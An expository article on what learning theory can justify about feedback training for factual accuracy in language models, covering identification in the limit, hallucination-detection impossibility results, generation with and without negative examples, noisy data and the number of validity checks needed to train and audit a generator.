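# What Learning Theory Can Justify About Feedback Training for Factual Accuracy in Language Models

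## Feedback training and what a learning guarantee says

Feedback training is the stage in building a language model when people or programs judge the model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers judged good more likely. Developers use it to shape tone, helpfulness and safety. They also hope it will reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model presents as true. Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a procedure can infer from examples, how many examples it needs, and what no procedure can infer.

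A recurring argument uses learning guarantees to justify feedback training. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove theorems about idealised error detectors and offer them as "theoretical support for feedback-based methodologies". Whether such a theorem supports any claim about a deployed model depends on what it assumes and exactly what it guarantees. The relevant property is factual reliability, meaning a low rate of false statements presented as true, on the questions users actually ask.

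### From raw text to feedback

Training starts with pretraining on a large body of text. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise, in the notation of *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025),

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{t-1}; \theta).$$

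No term in that sum measures whether a sentence is true. A sentence with a wrong date counts as much as one with the right date if both occur equally often. This stage produces the base model, and all later training is called post-training.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers that people have written to a set of prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as training a policy on demonstrations. A policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

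In feedback training, which comes next, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and the algorithm raises the expected score. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), this reinforces behaviour that earns high rewards and suppresses behaviour that earns low ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a function that developers have fitted to human judgements. Most versions add a "KL penalty" for drifting far from the starting model, and a method called DPO does not need a separate reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production teams usually keep updating the preference data, the test prompts and the reward model rather than running this pipeline once. A theorem about a single pass over a fixed set of judgements therefore covers only one round of the training.

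### One birthday, four kinds of feedback

Feedback comes in four main forms, and one question is enough to show how differently they inform a model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday in day-month form and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

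A truth label marks a single answer as correct or incorrect. If the answer is a date in a 365-day year, labelling 3 July "false" leaves 364 possibilities, while labelling the right date "true" leaves only one. If every date was equally likely beforehand, the "false" label carries about 0.004 bits of information and the "true" label about 8.5, so a model that guesses badly collects labels that are nearly useless for finding the date. Learning theorists call a statement explicitly labelled false a negative example.

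In a pairwise comparison, a rater chooses the better of two answers, but the choice doesn't show whether even the better one is true. If the answers are "3 July" and "15 June" and both are false, one still wins unless the rater can declare a tie or discard the pair. If they are "15 June" and "I don't know", the choice may only reflect what the rater likes to read. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that comparisons are easier to give than ratings and less prone to bias and inconsistency, but that each one conveys little information. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual way of turning comparisons into scores, allows for raters who sometimes err.

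Penalizing a wrong answer, such as 3 July, lowers its probability. Because probabilities sum to one, the probability of other answers must rise, but the penalty alone does not determine which ones. The lost probability could go to the right date, to "I don't know", or to another wrong date such as 15 June.

An automatic check replaces the rater with a program. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* defines the method as using a deterministic verifier, which computes a reward by comparing the model's answer with a reference answer. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) places the method in tasks with clear correctness criteria, such as mathematics and code. A birthday question also has a clear criterion, but it lacks a ready reference answer. A program can test code by running it, but it can't compute Adam Kalai's birthday from his name, so somebody has to have looked up the date. A checker that gives one point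 for a match and zero otherwise also gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong date, such as 3 July.

These forms of feedback overlap, since an automatic check can produce truth labels and a training algorithm can respond to a label or a low score with a penalty. Feedback of any form on Kalai's birthday gives no information about the date of anyone else's birthday, though a habit of answering "I don't know" might carry over to questions about other people.

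### Right eventually, or mostly right on schedule

The older kind of guarantee is learning in the limit, which dates to E. Mark Gold's work in the 1960s. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, presents it as a guessing game. A teacher has a set of numbers in mind and reveals its members one at a time. After seeing 6, the learner guesses the set {6}. After 18, it guesses the multiples of 6, and it keeps that guess after 60. The next number is 14, which is not a multiple of 6, so the learner changes its guess to the even numbers. The teacher never confirms a guess. The learner succeeds if its guess is always right from some finite point on.

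To apply this to language models, Karbasi and colleagues replace the set of numbers with the set of accurate statements (the theory's word for such a set is a "language") and let the candidate sets stand for the different ways the world might be. The guarantee then has this form:

*For every target, and for every order in which the examples arrive, there is a time after which the learner is always right.*

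The time may depend on the target, because "there is a time" comes after "for every target", and it may also depend on the order of the examples. In Shafer's game, the teacher must eventually reveal 14 but may first repeat 6, 18 and 60 a billion times, and the learner keeps its wrong guess throughout. The learner also gets no signal when it succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes an ornithologist who sees one black raven, conjectures that all ravens are black, and keeps that conjecture until she sees a raven of another colour. Her method always settles on the right answer about the ravens she will observe, but she may never be certain that it has.

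The other kind is the PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct", which stems from Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*. Its quantifiers come in a different order:

*For every error level ε and every failure probability δ, there is a number of examples n such that, for every target and every source of random examples, a learner with n examples has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.*

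Here the sample size is fixed first, and the same size must be enough for every target. In *Nonuniform Learnability*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain that the sample size may depend on accuracy and confidence but is uniform over labelling rules and data distributions.

A small calculation shows where such a number can come from. Suppose one of a million candidate rules for telling true statements from false ones is right, and statements are drawn at random with correct labels. A rule that errs on more than 1% of statements agrees with all n labels with probability below 0.99ⁿ. The chance that any such rule among the million agrees with every label is then below 1,000,000 × 0.99ⁿ, which drops under 5% at about 1,700 labels. With that many labels, we can choose any rule that agrees with all of them, without knowing in advance which rule is right, and have 95% confidence that it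 errs on at most 1% of further statements from the same source. But that remaining error may never go away, and the calculation doesn't show which statements the rule gets wrong.

Theorists have so far worked mostly on the first kind of guarantee for language generation. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, describe most of these results as qualitative, meaning that the training time is finite but unspecified. Such results help separate problems that more data can solve from problems that it cannot, but a developer can't use them to calculate how many labels to buy.

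### Lower bounds and ideal conditions

The guarantees above show that some method does at least this well. A lower bound instead shows that every method, or every method of some stated kind, has at least a certain error or needs at least a certain number of examples. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound for base models that involves the singleton rate, which is the number of facts seen exactly once in training divided by the number of training examples.

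Kalai and colleagues prove their result for training text that contains no errors. This makes the result stronger, because if a well-fitted model errs even after training on perfect text, adding half-truths to the text won't prevent those errors. They expect error rates to be higher still with real text, which is full of errors. Karbasi and colleagues choose their idealisations for the same reason. In their model every statement is plainly true or false, the training data are clean, and the detector has unlimited time and computing power, so bad data or limited computation can't explain a failure.

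A theorem that some method succeeds under ideal conditions is rather weak evidence about practice, while an impossibility theorem under the same conditions is fairly strong evidence that methods will run into trouble in practice. The proof of success may depend on every one of those ideal conditions, and it leaves open what happens when one of them doesn't hold.

An impossibility theorem about an ideal setting applies to practice only if the ideal setting is easier for the learner in every respect. One standard assumption makes it harder, because theorems about learning in the limit let an adversary choose the target and the order of the examples. Shafer gives the example of a man who eats at a cafeteria every day and orders pasta or soup but never salad. An ordinary observer concludes that he is unlikely to order salad tomorrow. In Gold's model, it makes no difference to the learner whether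 he ordered pasta and soup once each or a million times each. Real text has frequencies that a learner can use. Karbasi and colleagues reply that their results also hold for randomly generated data, which seems to answer the objection in their case. One would have to check whether the same is true of other impossibility theorems.

### Five questions to ask of a theorem

1. *What is the feedback?* A learner that receives only true statements is in a different position from one that receives statements with "true" or "false" attached. A theorem about truth labels also does not transfer by itself to RLHF, which typically runs on comparisons.

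2. *Is the feedback always correct?* If it is not, the way in which it goes wrong matters as much as how often. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) covers, among other cases, random labelling errors at a rate for which the learner knows an upper bound or can estimate one. Independent random errors tend to wash out over many labels. A false belief that all the raters share does not.

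3. *On which questions does the guarantee hold?* A PAC guarantee covers questions from the source that supplied the training examples, and it covers them on average. If obscure birthdays make up half a percent of that source, a model can get every one of them wrong and still meet a 1% bound. Users may also ask about things that no rater ever asked about.

4. *What does it cost in labels and in computation?* These are separate bills. Kalavasis and colleagues study a learner that receives random valid examples and has to build a generator whose outputs follow nearly the same distribution. With unlimited computing time, the number of examples it needs scales with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich the set of candidate rules is. With realistic computing time the picture changes. They construct a set of rules for which no efficient learner of this kind exists, assuming that a certain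 type of digital signature is secure, even though it is easy to find a rule that fits labelled data and easy to generate valid examples from a known rule.

5. *Does it concern detecting errors, generating answers or abstaining?* On random dates, a detector that rejects every proposed birthday is right 364 times out of 365, and it is no help in naming the date. Kalai and colleagues argue that generating valid answers is in a sense harder than classifying them, because a generator implicitly has to settle the validity of each candidate answer. They also point out that a model which always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors at all. A bound on errors therefore means little without some account of breadth, which is how much of the set of valid statements the generator can still produce.

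The cases run from perfect to fallible feedback. The first theorems assume labels that are never wrong, while later results allow for noisy comparisons and raters who cannot tell a true answer from a false one. Measured error rates in trained models come after the theory.

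## Labelled false statements make error detection possible in principle

### Learning a set from its members

The theorems of Karbasi and colleagues rest on a guessing game that E. Mark Gold posed in 1967. The learner has a list of candidate sets L₁, L₂, L₃, … and can check whether any item belongs to any candidate. The list may be infinite as long as it is countable, meaning its entries can be numbered. The adversary, acting as teacher, picks one candidate K as the target and must eventually reveal every member of it. Theorists call success in this game identification in the limit.

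The examples can expose only some wrong guesses. If a guess lacks a member of K, the adversary must eventually reveal that member, which shows that the guess is wrong. But if a guess contains all of K and something extra, no example will ever contradict it.

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out when a learner can avoid guesses that are too large. Her condition is that each candidate Lᵢ has a *tell-tale*, a finite set Tᵢ of its members such that no candidate containing all of Tᵢ is a proper subset of Lᵢ (a subset missing at least one member of Lᵢ). A countable list of candidates is identifiable in the limit if and only if it meets this condition.

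Tell-tales are enough because the learner can name the first candidate on the list that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale has already appeared in full. A wrong candidate listed before K either lacks a member of K or properly contains K. If it lacks a member, that member eventually appears and rules it out. If it properly contains K, its tell-tale can't lie wholly inside K, because K would then be a smaller candidate containing the tell-tale, which the condition forbids, so the tell-tale never appears in full. K itself passes both tests once its own tell-tale has appeared, and only finitely many candidates come before it, so the learner eventually settles on K.

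The multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on form a list that meets the condition. The number i alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of i, because any candidate that contains i consists of the multiples of some divisor of i and therefore contains all the multiples of i. A learner can name the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen so far.

Gold's example of a list on which every learner fails consists of the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all natural numbers. The set of all natural numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers whose largest member is m is contained in the candidate {1, …, m}, which is a proper subset of the natural numbers.

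This list can naturally be read in terms of facts. Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Let the number n stand for the statement "there are at least n pairs of twin primes". If there are finitely many pairs, the statements are true for n up to the total and false beyond it. If the twin prime conjecture is true, there are infinitely many pairs and all the statements are true. A reader who sees only true statements can't tell whether the total is very large or infinite.

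### The detection game

Karbasi and colleagues turn this into a game about errors. K is now the set of true statements, and G is the set of statements that a language model makes. The detector sees the true statements one at a time, in an order that the adversary chooses. At each step it may ask finitely many membership queries about G, of the form "would the model make statement x?", and it receives correct replies. It then outputs a verdict, which is 1 for "all clear" and 0 for "alarm". It succeeds if there is a time t* such that, for every later step t,

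$$d_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } G \subseteq K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A single false statement in G makes "alarm" the correct verdict. Since every deployed language model makes some false statements, a detector that always outputs "alarm" would be right about all of them but useless. The game is better suited to showing what kind of information separates true statements from false ones. Karbasi and colleagues suggest, as future work, a relaxed version of the task in which the detector only has to decide whether the density of false statements exceeds some threshold.

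Their Theorem 2.1 shows that a successful detector exists for a countable list of candidates if and only if the list is identifiable in the limit. The proof uses two constructions.

An identification algorithm can be turned into an error detector. At step t, the detector runs the algorithm on the examples so far to get a guess for K. It then checks the first t statements in a fixed ordering of all statements, and raises an alarm if the model would make any that are outside the guess. Once the algorithm has settled on K, a model that makes only true statements never triggers the alarm. If the model would make a false statement, the alarm stays on once t passes that statement's finite position in the ordering.

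The other direction, from detection to identification, is more surprising because a detector gives only a yes or no about a model, while identification requires naming one set out of infinitely many. The learner uses the detector by treating each candidate as a model. At step t, it takes those of the first t candidates that contain all the examples so far and runs a copy of the detector on each, with that candidate in the role of G. It then names the first candidate that gets an "all clear". The examples eliminate earlier candidates that lack a member of K, and the detector eliminates those that properly contain K, since a model that produced such a set would be making false statements. K itself eventually gets a lasting "all clear", so the learner settles on it.

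A detector that worked from true examples alone would thus solve Gold's problem, which is impossible for many lists. Karbasi and colleagues give the multiples of i as an example of a list with no detector. This example is wrong, because the greatest common divisor identifies the target and therefore yields a detector. The error remains in their revised version of June 2025, but it does not affect the theorem.

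Errors like this are a known risk in a young literature. In *GenLimitLib*, Li and Zhang (2026) translated claims from 30 papers in the area into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Of the 405 claims they recorded, 14 were inconsistent or contradicted as stated, and 5 more had a gap in the proof or were underspecified. Their library includes central parts of Gold's and Angluin's theory.

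### How an adversary defeats the detector

Gold's list illustrates the impossibility. If the model makes every twin-prime claim, G is the set of all natural numbers. The correct verdict is then "all clear" if K is also the set of all natural numbers, and "alarm" if K is {1, …, m} for some m. Queries about G don't help, because the answer is always yes.

The adversary first reveals 1, 2, 3, … in order. If it continues forever, K is the set of all natural numbers, so a successful detector must output "all clear" at some point. Suppose it does so when the adversary has reached 50. The adversary then keeps repeating 50. If it does this forever, K is {1, …, 50}, so the detector must switch to "alarm". As soon as it does, the adversary reveals 51, 52, 53, … until the detector returns to "all clear", and then repeats the latest number until the alarm comes back.

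If the detector does not switch its verdict at some stage, the adversary continues that stage forever, and the detector is wrong from then on. If the detector always switches, the adversary reveals every natural number over time. The right verdict is then "all clear", but the detector returns to "alarm" infinitely often and so never settles. This argument covers every possible rule for turning examples into verdicts, so a cleverer detector would not help.

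The argument requires a model with infinitely many possible statements. If G is finite, there is a detector that works from true examples alone for any list. At step t, it checks the first t statements in the ordering and reports an error if the model would make one that has not yet appeared among the examples. If all of the model's statements are true, they all eventually appear and the reports stop for good. If one is false, it never appears, and the reports continue indefinitely. A model with a finite vocabulary and a limit on answer length can produce only finitely many answers, so Theorem 2.1, taken literally, does not rule out a detector for any deployed model. However, the detector treats every statement the model would make as an error until an example confirms it, and confirming them all could take impractically long. If "infinite" is read informally as "too many to go through",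 the difficulty still applies to deployed models.

### One false label is enough

Gold had already noticed that negative examples change the problem. Karbasi and colleagues therefore consider a second game, in which the adversary goes through every statement in the domain and correctly labels it true or false. They prove in Theorem 2.3 that in this game a detector exists for every countable list of candidates.

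The detector in the proof checks, for each statement labelled "false", whether the model would make it. It outputs "all clear" until it finds such a statement and "alarm" from then on. A model that makes only true statements never triggers the alarm. If the model makes a false statement, that statement arrives with its label at some finite time, so the alarm is on from then at the latest. In the twin-prime example, if K is {1, …, 50} and the model makes every claim, the detector outputs "all clear" until one of the claims 51, 52, 53, … arrives with the label "false".

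This detector checks the model against a table of known falsehoods. It does not use the list of candidates or the "true" labels, and it would work even if the true statements formed no pattern. An alarm is conclusive, which is more than most guarantees in the limit provide, but an "all clear" means only that no labeller has yet come across a false statement that the model makes. The detector does not generalise from labelled statements to unlabelled ones.

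Practical detectors do draw such inferences. In one experiment that Karbasi and colleagues cite in support, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's internal states, using sentences labelled correct or incorrect. Such a classifier can also score unlabelled sentences. If it works, it does so because the internal states differ in some regular way between true and false sentences, and Theorem 2.3 neither assumes nor implies such a regularity. Karbasi and colleagues also describe SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales, which uses no labels. It samples several answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of fabrication.

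### Does the theorem support RLHF?

In their ICML 2025 abstract, Karbasi and colleagues write that their results reinforce why approaches such as RLHF have proven "so crucial" to reliability and safety. In the paper, they call expert feedback, particularly negative examples, "fundamentally necessary" for automated detection. The theorems show only that true examples alone do not suffice when the list of candidates fails Angluin's condition, and that complete, correct truth labels do suffice. They do not settle whether some other signal would also suffice, and for a list like the multiples of i, the detector needs no negative examples.

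The labels have to cover the whole domain. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, and the adversary may put the one that matters last. The theorem gives no bound on the wait. Karbasi and colleagues concede this and name the number of negative examples, along with the computing time, as open questions. (Hanneke and colleagues had earlier studied, in a different model, how many validity checks a generator needs.)

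The labels also have to be correct. Suppose a model makes only true statements, and a rater independently marks each one "false" with a probability of 1%. After 1,000 labels, the chance that the detector has raised no false alarm is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Once raised, a false alarm is permanent. A better detector could average over repeated labels, but the proof doesn't cover one. Karbasi and colleagues list noisy negative examples as another open question.

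Their model also leaves out prompts. They acknowledge this, but they defend the simplification only for the impossibility result. Theorem 2.3 seems easy to extend to prompts, because each question-answer pair can be treated as a single statement. The proof then works as before, although the domain to label is larger.

A more serious gap is that Karbasi and colleagues do not address how to remove an error once it is detected, which is what RLHF is meant to do. The theorem concerns a fixed set G, while RLHF changes the model, and with it G, at every update. If a developer trains a model to stop making one labelled false statement, the updated model may make another that is further down the list. The labels stay valid because they apply to statements rather than to a particular model, but any earlier finding that the model makes no false statements no longer applies.

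RLHF usually uses comparisons rather than truth labels. Karbasi and colleagues leave feedback other than explicit labels to later work, which fits poorly with the claim in their abstract. With the twin-prime statements, a rater could compare two claims and always prefer the more modest one, such as "at least 10 pairs" over "at least 1,000 pairs". This rater never ranks a false claim above a true one, because whenever the larger claim is true the smaller one is too. But the rater's choices are the same whether the total is 5, 500 or infinite, so they give the detector no information about which claims are false, and the adversary wins exactly as before. Theorem 2.3 therefore fails if comparisons replace truth labels, even when no comparison ranks a false claim above a true one.

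### Generating true statements without seeing false ones

Generating true statements is easier than detecting false ones, because a generator can choose its own statements while a detector has to judge whatever model it gets. Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced the corresponding game for generators in 2024. The adversary again reveals the members of K, and at each step the generator must output a statement it has not yet seen. The generator succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its outputs are true. Every candidate must be infinite, so that an unseen true statement always remains. They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list of candidates, using only true examples.

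The generator avoids false statements by preferring smaller candidates. After t examples, it considers those of the first t candidates that contain all the examples. One of these is *critical* if it is a subset of every other one that precedes it on the list. The generator outputs an unseen member of the last critical candidate. Once the examples have eliminated every candidate before K that lacks a member of K, the remaining candidates before K all contain K, so K is critical. Any later critical candidate must be a subset of K, so the last one is either K or a subset of K, and everything the generator outputs from it is true.

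In this framework, a generator needs no feedback to become valid in the limit. That weakens the case for feedback as a way to eliminate false statements, unless the generator must also meet another requirement, most naturally breadth.

Suppose every candidate in Gold's list also contains infinitely many correct sums, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5. A generator can then avoid false statements by outputting new sums for ever, without making any claim about twin primes. But it cannot always meet the stricter requirement that, from some time on, it be able to produce exactly the true statements. The adversary can reveal sums and all the twin-prime claims up to some number m, then only further sums until the generator can no longer produce a claim above m. A generator that meets the requirement must reach this point, since m could be the actual total. The adversary then reveals the claim m +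 1 and repeats the procedure. If this continues for ever, every twin-prime claim is true, but the generator's range falls short of the truth infinitely often.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) studied this conflict between validity and breadth in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. They call the loss of breadth "mode collapse" in their subtitle, meaning that a generator produces only a narrow part of what it could. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, summarise the 2024 result as showing that full coverage is as hard as identification. The difficulty also arises when examples are random instead of adversarially ordered. *On the Limits of Language Generation* establishes that Angluin's condition then determines which lists a learner can identify at an almost exponential rate.

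Correct truth labels remove the conflict. Suppose the learner always picks the first candidate on its list that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of K differs from K on at least one statement, and the label on that statement eliminates it. After finitely many eliminations, the learner settles on K and can generate any statement in it. Unlike the lookup in Theorem 2.3, this procedure extends finitely many labels to all the remaining statements, because the learner starts with a list guaranteed to contain the truth. For facts that no rule connects, such as people's birthdays, a list broad enough to contain the truth gives little basis for extending labels from one fact to another.

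How much false examples help depends on how much breadth is required. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, report that the original algorithm of Kleinberg and Mullainathan covers a vanishing fraction of the target for some lists, but that Kleinberg and Wei later found an algorithm that covers at least half of the target for every countable list, measured by density along a fixed ordering. Half is the best possible guarantee in this game because the generator may not repeat the adversary's examples. A generator can therefore achieve considerable breadth without false examples, and labels become necessary only when it must cover the whole target.

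### A fixed budget of questions

A developer can choose which statements to have checked. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a learner that can ask at each step whether a statement of its choice belongs to K and always gets a correct answer. With no limit on the number of questions, it can identify the target in any countable list by asking about every statement in turn. The time this takes depends on the target but no longer on the adversary's order. If Gold's list starts with the set of all natural numbers and the target is {1, …, 50}, the learner needs 51 questions, because the "no" for 51 leaves only one possible target. If the target is the set of all natural numbers, the learner's first guess is correct, but no finite number of answers can confirm it.

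Bai and colleagues also prove that if some generator succeeds with at most i questions, for any fixed number i, another generator succeeds with none. The second generator simulates the first and supplies the answers itself, giving "yes" for a statement that has already appeared among the examples and "no" for any other. Whenever a new example arrives, it restarts the simulation with updated answers. An answer can change only from "no" to "yes". With at most i questions in a run, there are finitely many possible sequences of answers, and the simulation never returns to an earlier one, so the answers eventually stop changing. The final answers are all correct, because a true statement with the answer "no" would eventually appear among the examples and change that answer. From then on, the simulated generator behaves exactly as it would with a real expert.

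A fixed budget of perfect labels does not make detection possible in the limit on Gold's list either. Suppose the model makes every claim and the detector can request labels for up to a million statements of its choice. The adversary labels each one true, reveals all the claims up to the largest one the detector asked about, and then continues the original game. After its last request, the detector is no better off than before. The same argument works for any fixed number of labels, so Theorem 2.3 does depend on an endless supply.

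Finite feedback is still useful, though the main benefit of a thousand labels may be that they save the developer time. The simulation waits for a statement to appear instead of asking an expert about it, and a guarantee in the limit holds however long the wait is.

### Permitted errors and false examples

A generator in these games must eventually stop making errors, which no deployed model has done. Panigrahi and colleagues relax the requirement and allow errors for ever, provided that in the long run they make up at most a fraction β of the outputs. For every β above zero, they construct a collection of candidates on which some algorithm achieves the rate β and no algorithm achieves a lower one. These collections have to be uncountable, meaning too large to number as a list, so the result does not prove that some rate of hallucination is unavoidable in general. For every countable list,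 Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator makes only finitely many errors. Computer programs can be numbered, so the sets of statements that some program can recognise form a countable list, and it is hard to see why a model of the world would need a larger collection.

Under their definitions, a generator can have a low error rate even when most of its distinct statements are false. Suppose a generator makes a new false statement at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and repeats one true statement at all other steps. After 1,024 outputs it has made 11 errors, a rate of about 1% that goes to zero as the run continues, but 11 of its 12 distinct statements are false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also analyse generators that are not allowed to repeat themselves, and find the same kind of hierarchy.

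A generator can cover more of the target if it is allowed to make errors. Strauss and colleagues consider an adversary who permanently withholds part of the target, much as a body of text leaves out many true statements. If the examples cover a steady 10% of the target, a generator that eventually stops making errors is guaranteed to cover 5%. A generator that may keep making errors, at a rate that falls to zero, can cover at least 90% without labels. The result assumes a countable list, so it applies more directly to the ordinary case than the hierarchy of rates does.

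Errors can also enter through the examples. Bai and colleagues construct collections for which generation is possible with clean examples but impossible once the adversary adds one false statement, and others that tolerate exactly i false statements. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (a different pair from the makers of GenLimitLib), find that when the time to success must not depend on the order of the examples, one false statement makes generation impossible for some collections, but any further finite number rules out no more. The collections affected in both papers are uncountable. For every countable collection, generation remains possible with any finite number of false examples, a result Li and Zhang credit to Raman and Raman.

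Generation is no longer always possible when the training text contains errors at a roughly constant rate, as real text does. According to Li and Zhang, Mehrotra and colleagues proved that generation remains possible for all countable lists if and only if the fraction of false examples goes to zero. An example shows why a constant 1% is too much. All statements are numbered and sorted into a hundred topics by their last two digits. In each of a hundred possible worlds, a different topic is entirely false and the other ninety-nine are true. The training text contains every statement once, in numerical order, so exactly 1% of it is false. The text is the same in every world, so it gives no clue about which topic is false. Any generator must draw at least 1% of its outputs from some topic in the long run, and in the world where that topic is false, its error rate is at least 1%. A generator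 that rotates through all the topics has an error rate of 1% in every world, and no generator can guarantee a lower one.

Here, correctly labelling one statement from each of ninety-nine topics is enough to identify the false topic. The generator can then avoid that topic and make no further errors. The theorem that a fixed number of questions adds nothing does not apply, because its simulation treats every statement in the examples as true.

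## How many checks it takes to train and audit a generator

Guarantees in the limit do not bound the number of labels a developer needs. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) counts the checks used by a learner that can have any item checked. The count depends heavily on what kind of generator the learner may output, and auditing a finished generator takes far fewer checks than training one.

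### Real data and a checker

The learner can draw random examples from a distribution p, which represents real data and contains nothing invalid. It can also submit any item to an *invalidity oracle*, an idealised checker that always correctly reports whether the item is invalid. For formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, the compiler can serve as the oracle. For ordinary sentences, Hanneke and colleagues suggest crowdsourcing.

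The learner starts from a class Q of candidate generators, such as neural networks up to a certain size, and judges each candidate q by two quantities:

$$\mathrm{Loss}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[L(q(x))], \qquad \mathrm{Inv}(q) = \Pr_{x \sim q}[x \text{ is invalid}].$$

L is a penalty for giving a real example a low probability. A natural choice is min(M, log 1/q(x)), which is the pretraining loss with a cap at M. A generator that only repeats a few safe statements has a high loss, so the loss rewards breadth. Inv is the error rate of the generator's own output. The learner must output a generator q̂ with

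$$\mathrm{Loss}(\hat q) \le \mathrm{Loss}(q^*) + \varepsilon_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Inv}(\hat q) \le \varepsilon_2,$$

where q* has the lowest loss of all candidates that never produce anything invalid. Nobody assumes that p itself belongs to Q. If it did, imitation and enough data would do, because a generator that matches error-free data makes no errors.

### Why the best fit can be mostly invalid

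Hanneke and colleagues use rectangles to illustrate the problem. The real data are spread evenly over an irregular valid region of the plane, and each candidate generates points evenly over some rectangle. Maximum likelihood, the aim of pretraining, can't give any real example probability zero, so it selects the smallest rectangle that contains all the data.

Suppose the valid region consists of the ten squares on the diagonal of a 10 × 10 grid. With enough data, the smallest rectangle containing the data is the whole grid, where 90% of the points are invalid, and more data will not change that. The best valid rectangle is a single diagonal square, which produces no errors but misses 90% of the real data. This choice is possible because the loss is capped at M. Without the cap, its loss would be infinite.

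Hanneke and colleagues describe a similar case for text. A model trained on children's poems and papers from the *Annals of Mathematics* may learn the style of the papers without learning to write a valid proof. The training text contains no failed proofs labeled as failures, so training on it does little to make the model favor poems over invalid proofs.

### A hidden list of ingredients

A *proper* learner must output a member of Q, while an *improper* learner may output any generator, such as several members of Q combined with a filter. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a proper learner may need a number of checks that grows exponentially with the dimension d, even when Q contains only d-dimensional rectangles.

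The construction is easier to follow with ingredients in place of coordinates. A dish is any set drawn from d ingredients. Every dish in the real data has exactly one ingredient, and all d are equally common. A hidden list contains d/3 of the ingredients. Dishes with fewer than d/6 ingredients are always valid, but a dish with d/6 or more is valid only if all its ingredients are on the hidden list. A candidate generator has its own list and includes each ingredient from that list in a dish with probability 1/2. Its loss is the share of real dishes that it can never produce.

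A generator that uses the hidden list makes no invalid dishes and has a loss of 2/3. The learner must come within 1/(2d) of that loss, and at most a quarter of its dishes can be invalid. Its list needs at least d/3 ingredients to meet the loss requirement. But if one of them is not on the hidden list, more than a quarter of the dishes are invalid. The learner therefore has to find the hidden list exactly.

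The real data are the same for every hidden list, so they don't help identify it. Checking a dish with fewer than d/6 ingredients always yields "valid", and checking one with more than d/3 always yields "invalid", so only dishes between these sizes can help identify the list. Hanneke and colleagues show that there are e^(d/216) possible lists of which any two share fewer than d/6 ingredients. A dish of d/6 or more ingredients fits at most one of these lists, so the reply "invalid" eliminates at most one. Even with unlimited data and computing time, there are about 22,000 lists to go through with 2,160 ingredients, and more than 10⁴³ with 21,600.

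An improper learner can output the single-ingredient dishes from the data. They are all valid, so its loss is zero, which is lower than the loss of q*. The data are easy to learn, and the difficulty comes only from the form the output must take. Developers who retrain a fixed network are like a proper learner, except that they can also filter the network's answers. The lower bound applies only to this class, and a large network may well be flexible enough to represent the easy solution.

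### Filtering a model through its successors

Hanneke and colleagues also give an algorithm for the improper case that works for every finite class Q:

1. Draw P real examples and start an empty list of known invalid items.
2. Among the candidates that give every listed item probability zero, find the one with the lowest loss on the P examples.
3. Generate T items from this candidate and have each one checked. If none is invalid, output the candidate and stop.
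4. Otherwise, add the invalid items to the list and go back to step 2, for at most R rounds.
5. If no candidate has passed after R rounds, pick one of the R candidates at random and filter it. If it generates an item that some later candidate could also have generated, output the item. If not, output a known valid item instead.

Only step 5 leaves the class Q. The filter works because later candidates have passed the checks on earlier ones. Suppose a later candidate could produce invalid items that make up at least ε₂/R of an earlier candidate's output. The T checks on the earlier candidate would almost certainly have caught one of these items, and step 2 would then have excluded the later candidate. So the invalid items each later candidate lets through almost certainly make up less than ε₂/R of the earlier candidate's output, and together they make up less than ε₂.

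The filter also has to let real examples through. For each real example, at most one round has a candidate that can generate it but no later candidate that can. A randomly chosen round is that one with probability at most 1/R, so the filter adds little to the loss when R is of order M/ε₁.

With probability at least 3/4, the output meets both targets, and the algorithm uses on the order of

$$\frac{M^2}{\varepsilon_1^2}\log|Q| \;\text{ real examples and }\; \frac{M^2}{\varepsilon_1^2\,\varepsilon_2}\log|Q| \;\text{ checks.}$$

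Repeating the procedure and auditing the results brings the probability as close to 1 as desired. For the ingredients, the number of checks grows like d³ instead of exponentially.

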